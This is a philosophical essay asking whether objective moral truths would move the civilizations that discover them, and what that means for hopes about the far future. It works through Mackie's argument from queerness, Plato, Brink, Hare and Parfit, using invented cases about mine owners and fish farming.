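# Moral Truth Without Moral Motivation: Objective Prescriptivity and Hopes for the Far Future

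## The step from knowing what is right to doing it

Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true, has a long-running dispute about motivation. Most people who conclude that they ought to do something feel some pull to do it, and philosophers disagree about whether the pull comes from the moral facts themselves, the act of judging, or desires the person already had. The dispute also matters for predictions about the far future, because one reason to expect that future to go well is that advanced civilizations will discover objective moral truths and live by them. That hope depends on moral knowledge leading to moral conduct. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held in 1977 that objective values, if there were any, would motivate anyone who knew them, and he counted this among his reasons for thinking there are none.

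### The argument for optimism

Spelled out, the hope is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, wants or feels.
2. Sufficiently capable civilizations will find out which ones.
3. Those who find out will act on what they have found.
4. Those who act on it will control enough of the future to decide how it goes.
5. So the future will probably be good.

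"Good" here means good by the standard of the moral truths, which may not match anyone's present standard. The argument also requires all four premises to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. Someone who rejects the argument can still expect a good future on other grounds, such as the record of moral progress so far.

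Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, lists "Discoverable Moral Reality" as one of six arguments that humanity's expansion into space would do more good than harm. If there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's stance, he writes, future beings "may discover and implement them". A civilization must both want to implement a moral truth and be able to. In support of the argument, Anthis cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano on how much human value systems have in common, such as the view that suffering is bad. That is fairly weak evidence, because members of one species with one evolutionary history would probably share many values whether or not moral facts exist. Anthis cautions that there may be no such facts, and that people may not care about them if there are. He imagines finding something that closely matched our idea of a moral fact and called for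 the creation of suffering, and he suspects that we might still feel no compulsion to create it. He adds that such a fact might be so unlike anything we know that nobody should be confident about how we would respond. He does not endorse the argument, and he thinks the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive.

Other reports of this hope come from people who doubt it. In *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, Buhler (2023) says that many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) seem to expect our successors to act eventually on some moral truth. His evidence is informal conversations and half-remembered podcasts, and he found no text that developed the idea. He thinks these longtermists are mistaken and lists seven conditions that would all have to hold for their expectation to come true. In Forethought's *Convergence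 and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what is truly valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not expect what they call WAM-convergence, meaning widespread, accurate and motivational agreement on morality.

Wei Dai comes closest to stating the full argument, in a paragraph of *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. In the first of his six possibilities, there are facts about which preferences one should have, just as there are facts about which theory of rational choice one should use. Species that manage to build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover all of these facts, so most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences. Minds that want only to make paperclips occasionally appear, but they remain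 a minor presence or more sophisticated minds take them over. Dai claims only that this possibility is plausible. Nobody in this group defends the whole argument, so any numbered version of it is a reconstruction.

Each premise has its own difficulties. The premise about discovery is intuitive. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, describes the idea that smarter people reason and learn better in general, and so should know more about morality too. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regime persecuted many of those scientists, and because we can only infer their moral knowledge from their conduct. On the premise about control, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*,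 allow that future agents may have more moral insight than we do, but think that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents.

The argument for optimism depends on the premise that those who find the moral truth will act on it, but this premise often gets no separate defense. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, denies that it is true of himself. In a passage that Buhler quotes, he imagines the moral truth published in a book. He would read it out of interest, feel no obligation to obey it, and "continue to do what I am most emotionally moved to do". The argument would fail for a civilization of people like him, even if they knew every moral truth. The eight cases in the following sections mainly test this premise.

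### Reasons, motives and judgments

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, wants or feels. Suppose all the shopkeepers in a town think it is fine to shortchange blind customers, and the customers never notice. A realist can say the shopkeepers are mistaken, much as they would be if they had all added up a bill wrongly. But this definition doesn't settle whether the shopkeepers will stop once someone convinces them of their mistake.

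A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favor of an act, whether or not it moves anyone. A bad tooth is a reason to see a dentist, even for a patient who keeps putting off the visit. Motivating force, by contrast, is the power to make someone want or tend to act. The patient's dread of the drill has strong motivating force, though it is a poor reason to stay home. If moral realism is true, the moral truth may give every civilization excellent reasons to behave well, but the argument for optimism also requires the moral truth to have motivating force.

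Ordinary factual knowledge does not seem to motivate people by itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), a person believes that an antibiotic will cure a certain infection. The belief moves her to take the drug if she has the infection and wants to get well, or thinks that she ought to; otherwise it may not move her at all. Followers of David Hume extend the point to moral beliefs, and hold that no belief moves anyone without an accompanying desire. They can cite a case in which two people both believe that giving to famine relief is a duty, but only one feels any inclination to give. Their opponents reply that the two may differ in some other belief, or that a stronger motive has overridden the second person's sense of duty. The Humean view is probably still dominant, but the dispute remains open. If the Humeans are right, learning the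 moral truth will move a civilization only if its members already have some relevant desire.

Judgment internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. Judgment externalism is the view that a person can sincerely make this judgment without any such motivation. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues give an example in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*. We expect someone who judges it wrong to eat meat to avoid it, and we tend to doubt her sincerity if she shows no sign of wanting to. Internalists think this doubt is justified. In their view, unless depression or weakness of will has interfered, she is insincere, does not understand what "wrong" means, or is only reporting what other people call wrong. Externalists think she may sincerely judge it wrong and not care.

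The main argument for internalism starts from how closely people's motives follow changes in their moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who joins protests outside an abortion clinic until a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting, at least if she is good and strong-willed. The internalist Michael Smith thinks the content of her moral judgment best explains this change. Externalists such as Sigrún Svavarsdóttir explain it by a standing desire to be moral, which good people have and others may lack. Both explanations fit people reasonably well, but they differ over distant descendants, aliens or machines, which may lack a desire that happens to be common among humans. An externalist can therefore be an optimist, but needs some reason to think that these civilizations will want to be moral.

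Judgment internalism is a claim about moral judgments, including false ones. On this view, an inquisitor who sincerely judges it right to burn heretics has some motivation to burn them. Existence internalism is a separate claim about moral facts. It holds that nothing could be good or right unless being aware of it could motivate someone. The values that Mackie found in Plato are an extreme case, since knowledge of them would overrule every contrary wish.

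If moral facts themselves move those who know them, a civilization that finds the truth gains a motivation to follow it that no false belief could supply in the same way. If moral judgments do the moving, a civilization has some motivation to follow whatever it believes, so the optimist needs those beliefs to be true. Judgment internalism also helps the optimist less than it first appears to. If a civilization recites the moral truth and ignores it, an internalist will deny that its members have really made the moral judgments. This preserves the link between judgment and motivation, but it doesn't change how the civilization treats the beings in its power. It also moves the doubt to the premise about discovery, because "knowing the moral truth" now includes caring about it, and clever civilizations may never know it in that sense.

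A guaranteed motive can also be weak. Someone may believe that she ought to give a tenth of her income to charity, feel some pull to do so, and still spend the money on a new kitchen. Almost all contemporary internalists claim only that moral judgments bring some motivation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides everything else. So even if judgment internalism is true, it does not establish the premise that those who find the moral truth will act on it.

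In Wei Dai's second possibility, most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover moral facts and be motivated by them, but that part does not fully control what they do. These beings eventually become, or build, agents whose values are a compromise between shared moral values and private ones. How good such a future would be depends on the terms of the compromise. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously the idea that even a mild moral preference might do a lot of good in a civilization so rich that it can satisfy its private wants with almost none of its resources. They also point out that some private wants grow with wealth. For example, a person might want to own ever more galaxies for the sake of owning them.

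### Two questions, and the use of invented cases

The cases bear on whether moral realism can support optimism only if moral facts guide action by their own nature. If so, the optimist has to defend something close to the objective prescriptivity that Mackie found incredible, and a realist who is also an externalist cannot base optimism on realism. If not, people need some other motive to act on what they know. The obvious candidate is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and the optimist then has to explain why the civilizations that matter would have it.

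The other question is whether an unmoved civilization, which knows the moral truth but has no motivation to follow it, is any better than an ignorant civilization, which does not know it. "Better" here means better for everyone the civilization affects, with no credit for knowledge as such. The unmoved civilization might be better because a later generation, or a dissenting minority, that did care could use the knowledge. But the knowledge might never be used, while an ignorant civilization whose members happened to be kind did a great deal of good. If the unmoved civilization is no better, then progress in moral knowledge gives the optimist no reason for hope without a further claim about motives.

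Most of the cases are invented, partly because there is no society that everyone agrees has found the moral truth. In real people, moral belief is also mixed with habit, sympathy, law and fear of gossip, and it is hard to tell which of them produced a good deed. An invented case can hold the knowledge fixed and remove the motive. It can also test claims about what is necessarily true. Judgment internalists say that no rational person could make a sincere moral judgment and remain wholly unmoved, so a single coherent example of such a person would refute them, even if that person had never lived.

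Being able to describe, without contradiction, a civilization that knows what is right but is not moved to do it tells us very little about how common such civilizations would be, and the argument for optimism claims only that the future will *probably* be good. An invented case also cannot prove that it is coherent. Its inventor stipulates that the characters know right from wrong, but an internalist will answer that they only use the words, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows he did wrong. Readers' reactions to these cases also deserve some caution, because moral judgment in humans usually comes with at least a little motivation, and minds with a different history might not be like that.

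## Plato's Form of the Good: values that move whoever knows them

The case most favorable to the optimist comes from Plato. J. L. Mackie used it in the first chapter of *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) to show what objective values would have to be like if there were any. Plato held that Forms such as the Good and the Just are eternal realities outside any mind, and that good things are good because they share in the Form of the Good. Mackie writes that knowing this Form would provide "both a direction and an overriding motive" (reproduced in Harvard University's lecture notes, 2018). A person who saw that something was good would know that she should pursue it and would do so, whatever her other desires and whatever desires were typical of her species. Mackie calls this feature "to-be-pursuedness", and wrong acts would have a matching "not-to-be-doneness".

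Plato concluded from this that the rulers in his *Republic*, who study for many years until they know the Forms, could then safely hold unchecked power. Mackie's *Extract 8* (2017), a reprint of one part of the chapter, gives Plato's reason, which is that the rulers' knowledge would impel them to promote the good "without any further motivation", overruling any contrary inclination. In Mackie's view, the main European tradition since Plato has also taken values to exist independently of our attitudes and to direct action by their own nature, a combination he calls objective prescriptivity. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought that pure reason could move people to act by itself, although he did not claim to explain how, and Henry Sidgwick described happiness as an end that reason absolutely prescribes.

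### A planet that learns to see the Good

Suppose a wealthy planet gets its metals from a moon, where the miners belong to a slow, docile species that feels pain as keenly as anyone. The mine owners work them to death and see nothing wrong with it. A university department on the planet then discovers how to see the Form of the Good, which takes twenty years of training. The first graduate is an heiress who meant to spend her share of the mines on a palace. She still likes palaces, but she sells the land for hers, frees her miners and pays for their doctors. Nobody has threatened or shamed her into it, and she had not been especially fond of miners before she enrolled. Her classmates do much the same, including one who signed up to avoid military service.

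On this planet the optimist does not have to defend the premise that those who find the moral truth will act on it. An unmoved civilization could not exist there, because anyone who remained unmoved would not yet know the truth. Learning more of the moral truth would always make people more motivated. Mackie made a related point against R. M. Hare, who saw no difference between a world with objective values and a world without them. Mackie replied that where there are objective values, people could acquire a new concern merely by finding something out.

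The optimist still has to address the difference between knowing the good and being acquainted with it, since Mackie writes of both. An art critic can convince a man that a painting is beautiful when the man has never seen it and has no wish to, but standing in front of it might affect him quite differently. If only the sight of the good moves people, the planet's other citizens may accept the department's findings on good authority, and so know in the usual sense that the mines are wrong, yet leave them as they are. The optimist also has to defend the premise about control. Two hundred graduates can't do much for the miners if the other owners command the fleet, which is presumably why Plato wanted to put the graduates in charge. So knowledge alone would make the future good only if the people who controlled it had seen the good for themselves.

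### The argument from queerness

Mackie thought that no such training could succeed, because there is nothing of this kind to see. He called his main argument for this the argument from queerness, meaning strangeness. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When people make moral judgments, they ordinarily assume that they are describing something objectively prescriptive.
2. Objectively prescriptive values would be of an entirely different kind from everything else we know of.
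3. We could know about them only through a special faculty, of an entirely different kind from our other ways of knowing.
4. We should not believe in things or faculties as strange as these unless we need them to explain something, and we do not need them.
5. So we should conclude that there are no objectively prescriptive values, and that the ordinary assumption is false.

Premise 1 is a claim about moral concepts, and the evidence for it is how people use moral language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* contrasts two instructions. "Go to bed now" is usually advice for someone who wants a decent night's sleep, and the speaker should withdraw it if the listener has no desire that going to bed would satisfy. But nobody withdraws "Don't murder children" because the listener enjoys murdering them. Mackie thinks that people who say such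 things ordinarily suppose that the requirement is part of the nature of things, regardless of who accepts it.

Premise 2 is the metaphysical half of the argument. An encyclopedia entry, *The Argument from Queerness*, identifies three ways in which objective values would be strange. They would motivate people without depending on anyone's attitudes, and they would give people reasons without depending on anyone's desires. They would also have an odd relation to natural facts. Philosophers say that moral facts *supervene* on natural facts, meaning that there can be no moral difference without a natural one. If two mines were alike in every natural respect, then either both would be wrong or neither would. Yet no description of the shafts and the deaths seems to entail logically that either mine is wrong. Other things may be strange in different ways. Numbers are odd if they exist outside space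 and time, but someone who learns that 91 is not prime does not feel impelled to act on it.

The epistemological half, premise 3, depends on the metaphysical half, as the Stanford entry points out. We would need a peculiar faculty to detect moral values only if the values themselves were peculiar.

Summaries of the argument often leave out premise 4, although strangeness proves little without it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who reviewed Mackie's book alongside Gilbert Harman's for The New York Review of Books in 1978, objected that queerness in itself is no better an argument against objective values than against electrons, which can get from one point to another without passing through the points between. He thought Harman had the argument Mackie needed. When a physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "That is a proton", the best explanation of her thought includes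 a real proton. But if a passer-by sees children set fire to a cat and thinks it is wrong, her moral principles are enough to explain her judgment, whether or not there is any fact of wrongness. Morton and Sampson (2014), in *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness*, also conclude that the most plausible version of the argument rests on parsimony, the principle that we should not believe in more kinds of things than we need. They think even this version is no problem for moral non-naturalists, who hold that moral facts lie outside the subject matter of the natural sciences.

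The planet in the example would have evidence for objective values, something like a vapor trail. If students from hostile nations, with different upbringings and ambitions, kept leaving the training with the same overriding motive, objective values would be one serious explanation, though indoctrination would be another. Hart allows for evidence of this sort. He says someone might argue that morality as we know it is best explained by values that influence rational people whatever their other motives, although he finds Mackie's rival explanations convincing. Nothing in human history looks much like the graduates' change of heart. That is probably the best evidence against values of Plato's kind, but it is weaker evidence against other kinds of moral fact, because most of them would not have such dramatic effects.

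### What Mackie concluded

Most philosophers take Mackie to have concluded that nothing is right or wrong. On this standard interpretation, moral obligations would have to be objectively prescriptive to exist, and since nothing is objectively prescriptive, there are no moral obligations. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that this is a misreading. By Berker's count, Mackie states forty-six times in the chapter that there are no objective values and fourteen times that there are no objective moral values, but never that there are no moral values. Mackie also calls his view moral subjectivism and spends the second half of the book defending a moral theory of his own. Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving. Berker sees no inconsistency, because on his interpretation Mackie thinks that moral values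 do exist and depend on our desires, goals and choices. The error in Mackie's "error theory" is then only that people mistake these values for objective ones.

Berker admits that some of the evidence is awkward. Mackie once writes that his thesis could be stated as the claim that value statements are neither true nor false, though he immediately adds that this wording invites misinterpretation. He also calls himself a moral skeptic, a strange name for someone who believes in moral values.

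Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, reaches a similar conclusion and builds on a paper by Victor Moberger. Mackie tends to write that "many" moral judgments, or those of "most people", assume objectivity, which suggests that some do not. Ridge compares moral language to the word "luck". Some gamblers use it for a quality that makes a person likely to win the next hand, but no such quality exists. Others mean only that someone has done better than anyone could have predicted, which is often true. Ridge thinks that Mackie wanted to remove the faulty uses of moral language and keep the sound ones, in which people state what some moral institution requires while endorsing its requirements.

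The case against the standard interpretation of Mackie looks strong, even though no interpretation fits every sentence. But it makes almost no difference to the argument for optimism. Someone can still hold moral error theory, whether or not Mackie did. If he was a subjectivist, the moral truths he accepted are ones that people make. The mine owners have a moral institution too, and it permits the mines, so they could study its requirements for three centuries without finding a reason to free anyone.

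### Motives or reasons

The Stanford entry observes that Mackie's two illustrations of objective prescriptivity do not quite match. The first is Plato's Form of the Good, which motivates anyone who comprehends it. The second comes from the early eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke, who thought that some actions necessarily fit some situations, so that the situation itself would demand the action. In Clarke's picture, a drowning child's situation demands rescue whether or not anyone feels the demand.

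Interpreters therefore disagree about what Mackie found strange. Richard Garner, in a 1990 article, and Richard Joyce take him to be talking about reasons. According to Berker, David Brink reads him as appealing sometimes to motives and sometimes to reasons. Jonas Olson, in a 2014 book on moral error theory, finds two separate arguments in Mackie and thinks the one about reasons is better. Olson finds it strange that a fact could count in favor of an act regardless of anyone's desires or the rules of any role or activity. Ordinary reasons depend on one or the other. A café's good coffee is a reason to go there for someone who wants good coffee, and having touched a chess piece is a reason to move it for someone playing chess. But if the moral truth gives a mine owner a reason to free her miners, she has that reason even if she has no desire to free them and has never joined a practice that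 requires it.

Mackie's later writing supports this reading. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) he explains that objective prescriptions would give reasons independent of the agent's desires or purposes. In 1978 Hart also took the central issue to be whether there is anything a person must do "just as a rational agent". Mackie thought it natural to say that a stranger's suffering is a reason for me to help, whatever I want. But he held that this way of talking is legitimate only because of a human institution, like promising or chess, that nobody is logically committed to joining.

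Mackie did not think that anyone could successfully defend theism, but he allowed that if God existed, objective prescriptions would not be mysterious, because someone would be issuing them. Garner says that it is hard to make sense of "a demand without a demander". But a demand need not motivate those who know of it. In Genesis, Adam eats the fruit that he knows God has forbidden.

If values only give reasons, by contrast, a whole civilization on the planet could know them without being moved by them. After twenty years of training, the heiress knows that she has a conclusive reason to free her miners, but she may still build the palace instead. The realist can explain why that would be a mistake, but the explanation wouldn't help the miners.

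### Brink's reply and what it costs the optimist

Moral realists can easily answer the argument about motives by saying that moral facts do not need to move anyone. Brink (1984), in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, gave this answer its best-known form. The essay *What's So Queer About Morality?* describes Brink's target as the view that "it is a conceptual truth that moral considerations provide sufficient motive for action". He thinks this is false, since we can conceive of an amoralist, a person who makes sincere moral judgments and does not care about them. Without that assumption, moral facts seem much less strange. They can supervene on physical and other nonmoral facts, and we can test our moral beliefs by how well they cohere with one another and with everything else we believe. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory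 Spring 2019* (2019), Brink's view is that we learn about human flourishing with the normal tools of the social sciences. Brink treats reasons much as he treats motives. He thinks moral requirements apply to everyone, but whether they give a particular person a reason to act depends on that person's interests and desires.

Philosophers have raised several objections to this reply. The entry on the argument from queerness criticizes the popular comparison in which moral facts supervene on natural facts as minds supervene on brains. We can imagine minds in something other than physical matter, but on a naturalistic view it makes little sense to imagine values that rest on anything except natural facts. Copp (1991), in *Moral realism*, objects that Brink's approach cannot explain the normativity of moral judgment, meaning its authority over what we should do. A defender of Mackie can also use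 a weaker premise. Even if the link between morality and motivation is not a conceptual truth, most people may believe that moral requirements can move us whatever we already want. If that belief is false, ordinary moral thinking still contains a mistake.

These objections may show that Brink has kept too little of what people mean by morality. But the facts he keeps could well exist, and a realist who wants to survive Mackie's argument has an incentive to give up at least as much of it as he does. A 2020 thesis by Townend defends a realism about goodness that includes no moral reasons or obligations.

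On a planet where Brink is right, ethicists work much like public health researchers. They measure the miners' pain, their lifespans and the friendships that the shift system breaks up, and they establish, about as firmly as geologists establish the age of a rock, that the mines are wrong. The owners can accept all of this research and still order more drills, just as tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes after their own scientists had linked smoking to cancer. A cruel owner might even find the research useful, because someone who knows what makes a creature flourish also knows how to make it suffer. This realism is fairly easy to defend, but it gives the owners no new motive.

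The easiest defense of realism does remove the guarantee, but the optimist claims only that the future will *probably* be good. A more likely view can support that claim better, even without a guarantee. Suppose someone gives a 5 percent chance to values of Plato's kind, which always move those who know them, and a 50 percent chance to moral facts of Brink's kind. She also thinks a civilization that knew Brink's facts would have a 20 percent chance of caring enough to act on them. The chance that there is a moral truth and that those who know it will act on it is then 15 percent, with 5 points from Plato and 10 from Brink. If the chance of caring falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, the total falls to 7.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that once Plato's values look unlikely, most of the hope depends on what distant civilizations will want, which arguments for moral realism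 don't estimate.

### Attempts to keep the link with motivation

Tännsjö (2015), in *A realist and internalist response to one of Mackie’s arguments from queerness*, tries to keep both objective prescriptivity and a necessary link with motivation. He agrees that nobody accepts a normative claim without being motivated by it, but he explains this by what we count as accepting a claim, not by any magnetic force in the moral properties. If someone has no readiness at all to follow a moral rule in practice, we say that she has not really accepted it. If this is right, a realist can be an internalist about motivation without believing in anything like Plato's Form of the Good.

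The optimist gains very little from Tännsjö's sense of acceptance, in which people accept a moral claim only if it motivates them. All vegetarians avoid meat, because we do not call people vegetarians unless they do, but this definition does not lead anyone to avoid meat. Similarly, owners who agree with the department's findings and keep the mines open without a qualm have not accepted those findings in Tännsjö's sense. As with judgment internalism in general, the doubt remains, but here it is about whether civilizations will ever accept the moral truth.

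Another proposal is that values are like colors. Perhaps being red is just looking red to normal observers in normal light, and being valuable is just appearing valuable to competent judges in favorable conditions, where the appearance includes being moved. It would then not be strange that competent judges are moved by what they know to be valuable. But value would depend on how those judges respond, so it would not be independent of what anyone thinks, wants or feels, as moral realism requires. The optimist would also have to show that future civilizations will respond as those judges do.

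A further argument, also in the entry on queerness, threatens Plato's picture. Suppose a woman correctly believes that she ought to do something and is motivated to do it. If her belief were false but everything seemed exactly the same to her, she would presumably be just as motivated. So her own state of mind moves her, and it can be the same whether or not it matches a real value. A follower of Plato can reply that seeing the good is different from only seeming to see it, as seeing water is different from seeing a mirage. That is true, but either can motivate a person, just as a thirsty traveler will walk toward a mirage as well as toward water.

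Jamie Dreier's *Mackie's Realism* (2009) suggests that Mackie was wrong to look for the strangeness in moral properties. Dreier compares this to a mistake in E. B. White's novel *Charlotte's Web*, where a spider writes words of praise for a pig in her web and the neighbors marvel at the pig instead of the spider. The alternative is to explain the special features of moral thought by the thinker's psychology. If the pull to act morally comes from there, a civilization with a different psychology might know everything we know about right and wrong and feel no such pull.

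### Would a fully rational civilization be moved?

A realist who finds Brink's position too thin can defend universal reasons directly, by arguing that other kinds of reasons would be equally strange. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, has a reason to believe that the match is off, and this reason does not seem to depend on what she wants. Terence Cuneo argues that if queerness rules out moral reasons, it also rules out reasons for belief. That would have been a problem for Mackie, who presumably thought his readers had good reason to believe his conclusions. Russ Shafer-Landau extends the point to self-interest, arguing that if it is mysterious that a stranger's pain could give me a reason to act, it is equally mysterious that satisfying my own desires could.

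Olson accepts the consequence and denies that there are any such independent reasons for belief. He holds that people engaged in reasoning have reasons to follow its rules only in the way that chess players have reasons to follow the rules of chess. Few philosophers will want to go that far. The comparison may also prove less than realists hope. The entry on queerness points out that the reasons that bind everyone might concern only consistency among a person's beliefs and desires. Someone could satisfy all of those reasons and still run a mine that kills its workers.

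Suppose, however, that realists win this argument completely, and that the moral truth does give everyone a reason to follow it. The optimist can then try to recover the guarantee:

1. The moral truth gives everyone a reason to act on it, whatever they want.
2. A fully rational agent who recognizes a reason is moved by it.
3. The civilizations that discover the moral truth will be fully rational.
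4. So they will be moved by it.

Some ethical rationalists defend a version of premise 2. They hold that judging an act right tends to cause motivation to do it, and that a person who makes the judgment without being motivated is not practically rational. On this view, the heiress who knows she should free her miners but feels no motivation to do so would be irrational, like someone who adds up a column of figures correctly and then believes a different total.

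The word "rational" is ambiguous in this argument. It often means having consistent beliefs and pursuing one's goals effectively. The mine owners may do both very well, and it is far from obvious that they must therefore be moved by the miners' suffering. Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams both denied that acting immorally is necessarily irrational. "Rational" can also mean responding to whatever reasons there are, including moral ones. Premise 2 is then true by definition, but premise 3 becomes doubtful, because it is unclear why an advanced civilization should be rational in that sense. Even a civilization that was might not free the miners, if its reasons to want metal outweighed its moral reasons to free them.

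Technical success gives some evidence about which reasons a civilization responds to. Engineers who ignored evidence about how metals behave under stress would launch few ships, so we can expect a spacefaring civilization to respond well to reasons for belief. It probably responds to some moral reasons too, since people who constantly cheated and killed one another could hardly build ships together. But building ships requires this restraint only toward people whose cooperation the builders need. The miners have no say in whether the ships fly, so their owners could ignore every moral reason to free them and go on building for a very long time.

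## Hare's two worlds: the same concerns with and without objective values

R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher whom Mackie was answering, thought that nobody could say what difference objective values would make. He argued for this in "Nothing Matters", an essay that Hauskeller (2017) dates to 1957. It opens with a young Swiss guest at Hare's house, who read a book by Albert Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. They agreed that people use it to express concern, and that concern is always somebody's concern. The guest had to admit that he cared about many things himself, and by Hare's account he ate a hearty breakfast the next morning.

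Hare thought his guest had mistaken mattering for something that things do, as clocks tick. Anyone who looks for this activity will find none, and may conclude that nothing matters. The guest could have answered that he never doubted that people care about things, but worried that this caring might be all there is. Hare says he does not understand this worry. When a woman thinks an act is wrong, an objectivist says she has a moral intuition and a subjectivist says she has an attitude of disapproval. Hare thinks they are using different words for the same familiar experience.

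Hare then imagines two worlds, one with objective values and one that has lost them. People in the second world go on caring about the same things, so parents in both worlds sit up with sick children. Hare concludes that there is no difference between the worlds. If he is right, an optimist who starts from moral realism has not yet given any reason to expect one future over another.

Hauskeller asks whether there is really no difference between "this is important" and "I find this important", but he is inclined to side with Hare because he does not see how things can matter without mattering to someone. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle the question, because a fish's pain presumably matters to the fish, and a fisherman who finds it unimportant may still be wrong.

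### Acquiring a concern by finding something out

Mackie agrees that people could go on caring about the same things whether or not there are objective values. But he thinks the two worlds would still differ, because in one of them something validates some of people's concerns. He compares Hare's argument to an old dispute about matter. In a world like the one George Berkeley described, with only minds and their ideas, people might have exactly our experiences. It doesn't follow that their world is the same as one that also contains rocks, unless a difference that nobody can experience is no difference at all. Mackie thinks Hare's argument has the same weakness.

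He also points out that Hare considers only people who already have their concerns, not how they acquired them. If there are objective values, a person could acquire a concern by letting the way things are control her thinking. Otherwise, a new concern can only be a new development in her feelings, which eighteenth-century writers would have called passion or sentiment.

Suppose a civilization farms fish by the billion and has never given them much thought. Its biologists then show that fish feel pain. If there are no objective values, there is nothing more to discover about how to treat fish. Some citizens feel sorry for them and others don't, and what happens next depends on how sympathetic people are and perhaps on which side is more persuasive. If there are objective values, the citizens could also discover that the pain is bad, whether or not they feel sorry for the fish.

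This matters most to a civilization that is still revising its values, since it may revise them many more times. Its distant colonies may start out with very different concerns. If there are objective values to discover, the colonies could come to agree for the same reason their astronomers agree about the distance to a star, and each could correct its mistakes. Without objective values, they might still agree, since, as Mackie allows, everyone may happen to value the same things. But they could just as well agree that fish don't matter, and no discovery could show that they were mistaken.

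Mackie's reply requires that people's beliefs about value respond to the values, and that their concerns respond to their beliefs. With values like Plato's Form of the Good, concerns follow beliefs automatically. But suppose every citizen learns that the fishes' pain is bad, and nobody minds it more than before. People's concerns are then still the same in Hare's two worlds, and the farms stay open in both. One world has a true report about the fishes' pain, and its values still validate some concerns, but the difference Mackie pointed to, in how people acquire concerns, is gone.

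### Whether concerns follow beliefs

Human concerns probably do depend on beliefs about value, at least roughly. Guy Kahane (2016), in *If Nothing Matters*, calls it something of a truism that people's concerns follow these beliefs fairly closely. Someone who loved bird-watching but now finds it completely pointless will probably stop caring about it. Beliefs about value might change what people care about directly, or through a standing desire for whatever has value. Philosophers call the moral version of this desire, to do what is right or best whatever that turns out to be, *de dicto* moral motivation.

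Kahane's truism allows for exceptions, such as weakness of will. Many people who agree that factory farming is cruel still buy factory-farmed chicken. The truism is also a claim about human psychology, so it gives some reason to expect that people like us would respond to a moral discovery, but much less reason to expect this of other minds.

It also raises a problem for Hare's stipulation that people in the world without values keep the same concerns. They might find out that it has no values. Kahane argues that the absence of value would change nothing by itself, but that believing in it might change a great deal:

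1. Someone who comes to believe that nothing is good or bad will stop believing that suffering is bad, just as someone who decides that there are no witches will stop believing that her neighbor is one.
2. People who come to think that something they cared about is worthless normally stop caring about it.
3. So people who came to believe that nothing is good or bad would probably stop caring about many of the things they care about now.

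Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn expect our concerns to survive such a belief, and Mackie thought that any loss of concern might be temporary. Kahane replies that anyone who expects us to go on as before must hold that beliefs about value don't significantly affect what people care about, which is hard to accept.

Kahane's argument assumes that when people call something good, they mean objectively good. If Hare is right about what such words mean, people who learned that there are no objective values would have no belief to give up. But if Kahane's assumption is correct, a civilization's discoveries about value could affect its concerns in both of Hare's worlds. In the world without objective values, the effect might be harmful, because the discovery could weaken any sympathy people had for the fish. The optimist usually assumes that learning the truth about morality makes a civilization better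 off, and that might be false if the truth is that there are no objective values.

### Parfit: what matters and what moves people

Derek Parfit, in *Normativity* (2006), rejects Hare's comparison because he thinks one of the two worlds is inconceivable. He imagines an empiricist who thinks that 5 + 3 = 8 is true only because people who add these numbers nearly always get 8. This empiricist could describe a world where arithmetical truths are not necessary, point out that its mathematicians reach the same answers as ours, and ask what the difference is. We cannot conceive of a difference, but only because we cannot coherently suppose that arithmetical truths are not necessary. Similarly, if intense suffering is bad, it is bad in every possible world, and nothing could remove the badness and leave the suffering as it was. If suffering could not have the property of being bad, it is bad in no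 possible world. Parfit leaves open which of these is true.

If this is right, we can't compare two possible worlds as Hare does, but we can still compare two hypotheses about our own world. Someone who doesn't know whether 8,051 is prime can work out what would follow in either case, though only one is possible. The optimist can treat moral realism the same way.

Parfit also thinks that many philosophers confuse the normative force of a reason with motivating force. Bernard Williams imagined a man who maltreats his wife and whom no amount of informed and rational deliberation would change. Williams asked what we would add by saying that this man has a reason to treat her better, and how such a reason would affect people like him. Parfit replies that "even if moral truths cannot affect people, they can still be truths". A realist can therefore tell Hare that objective values make a difference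 to what matters, even if people in both worlds care about the same things.

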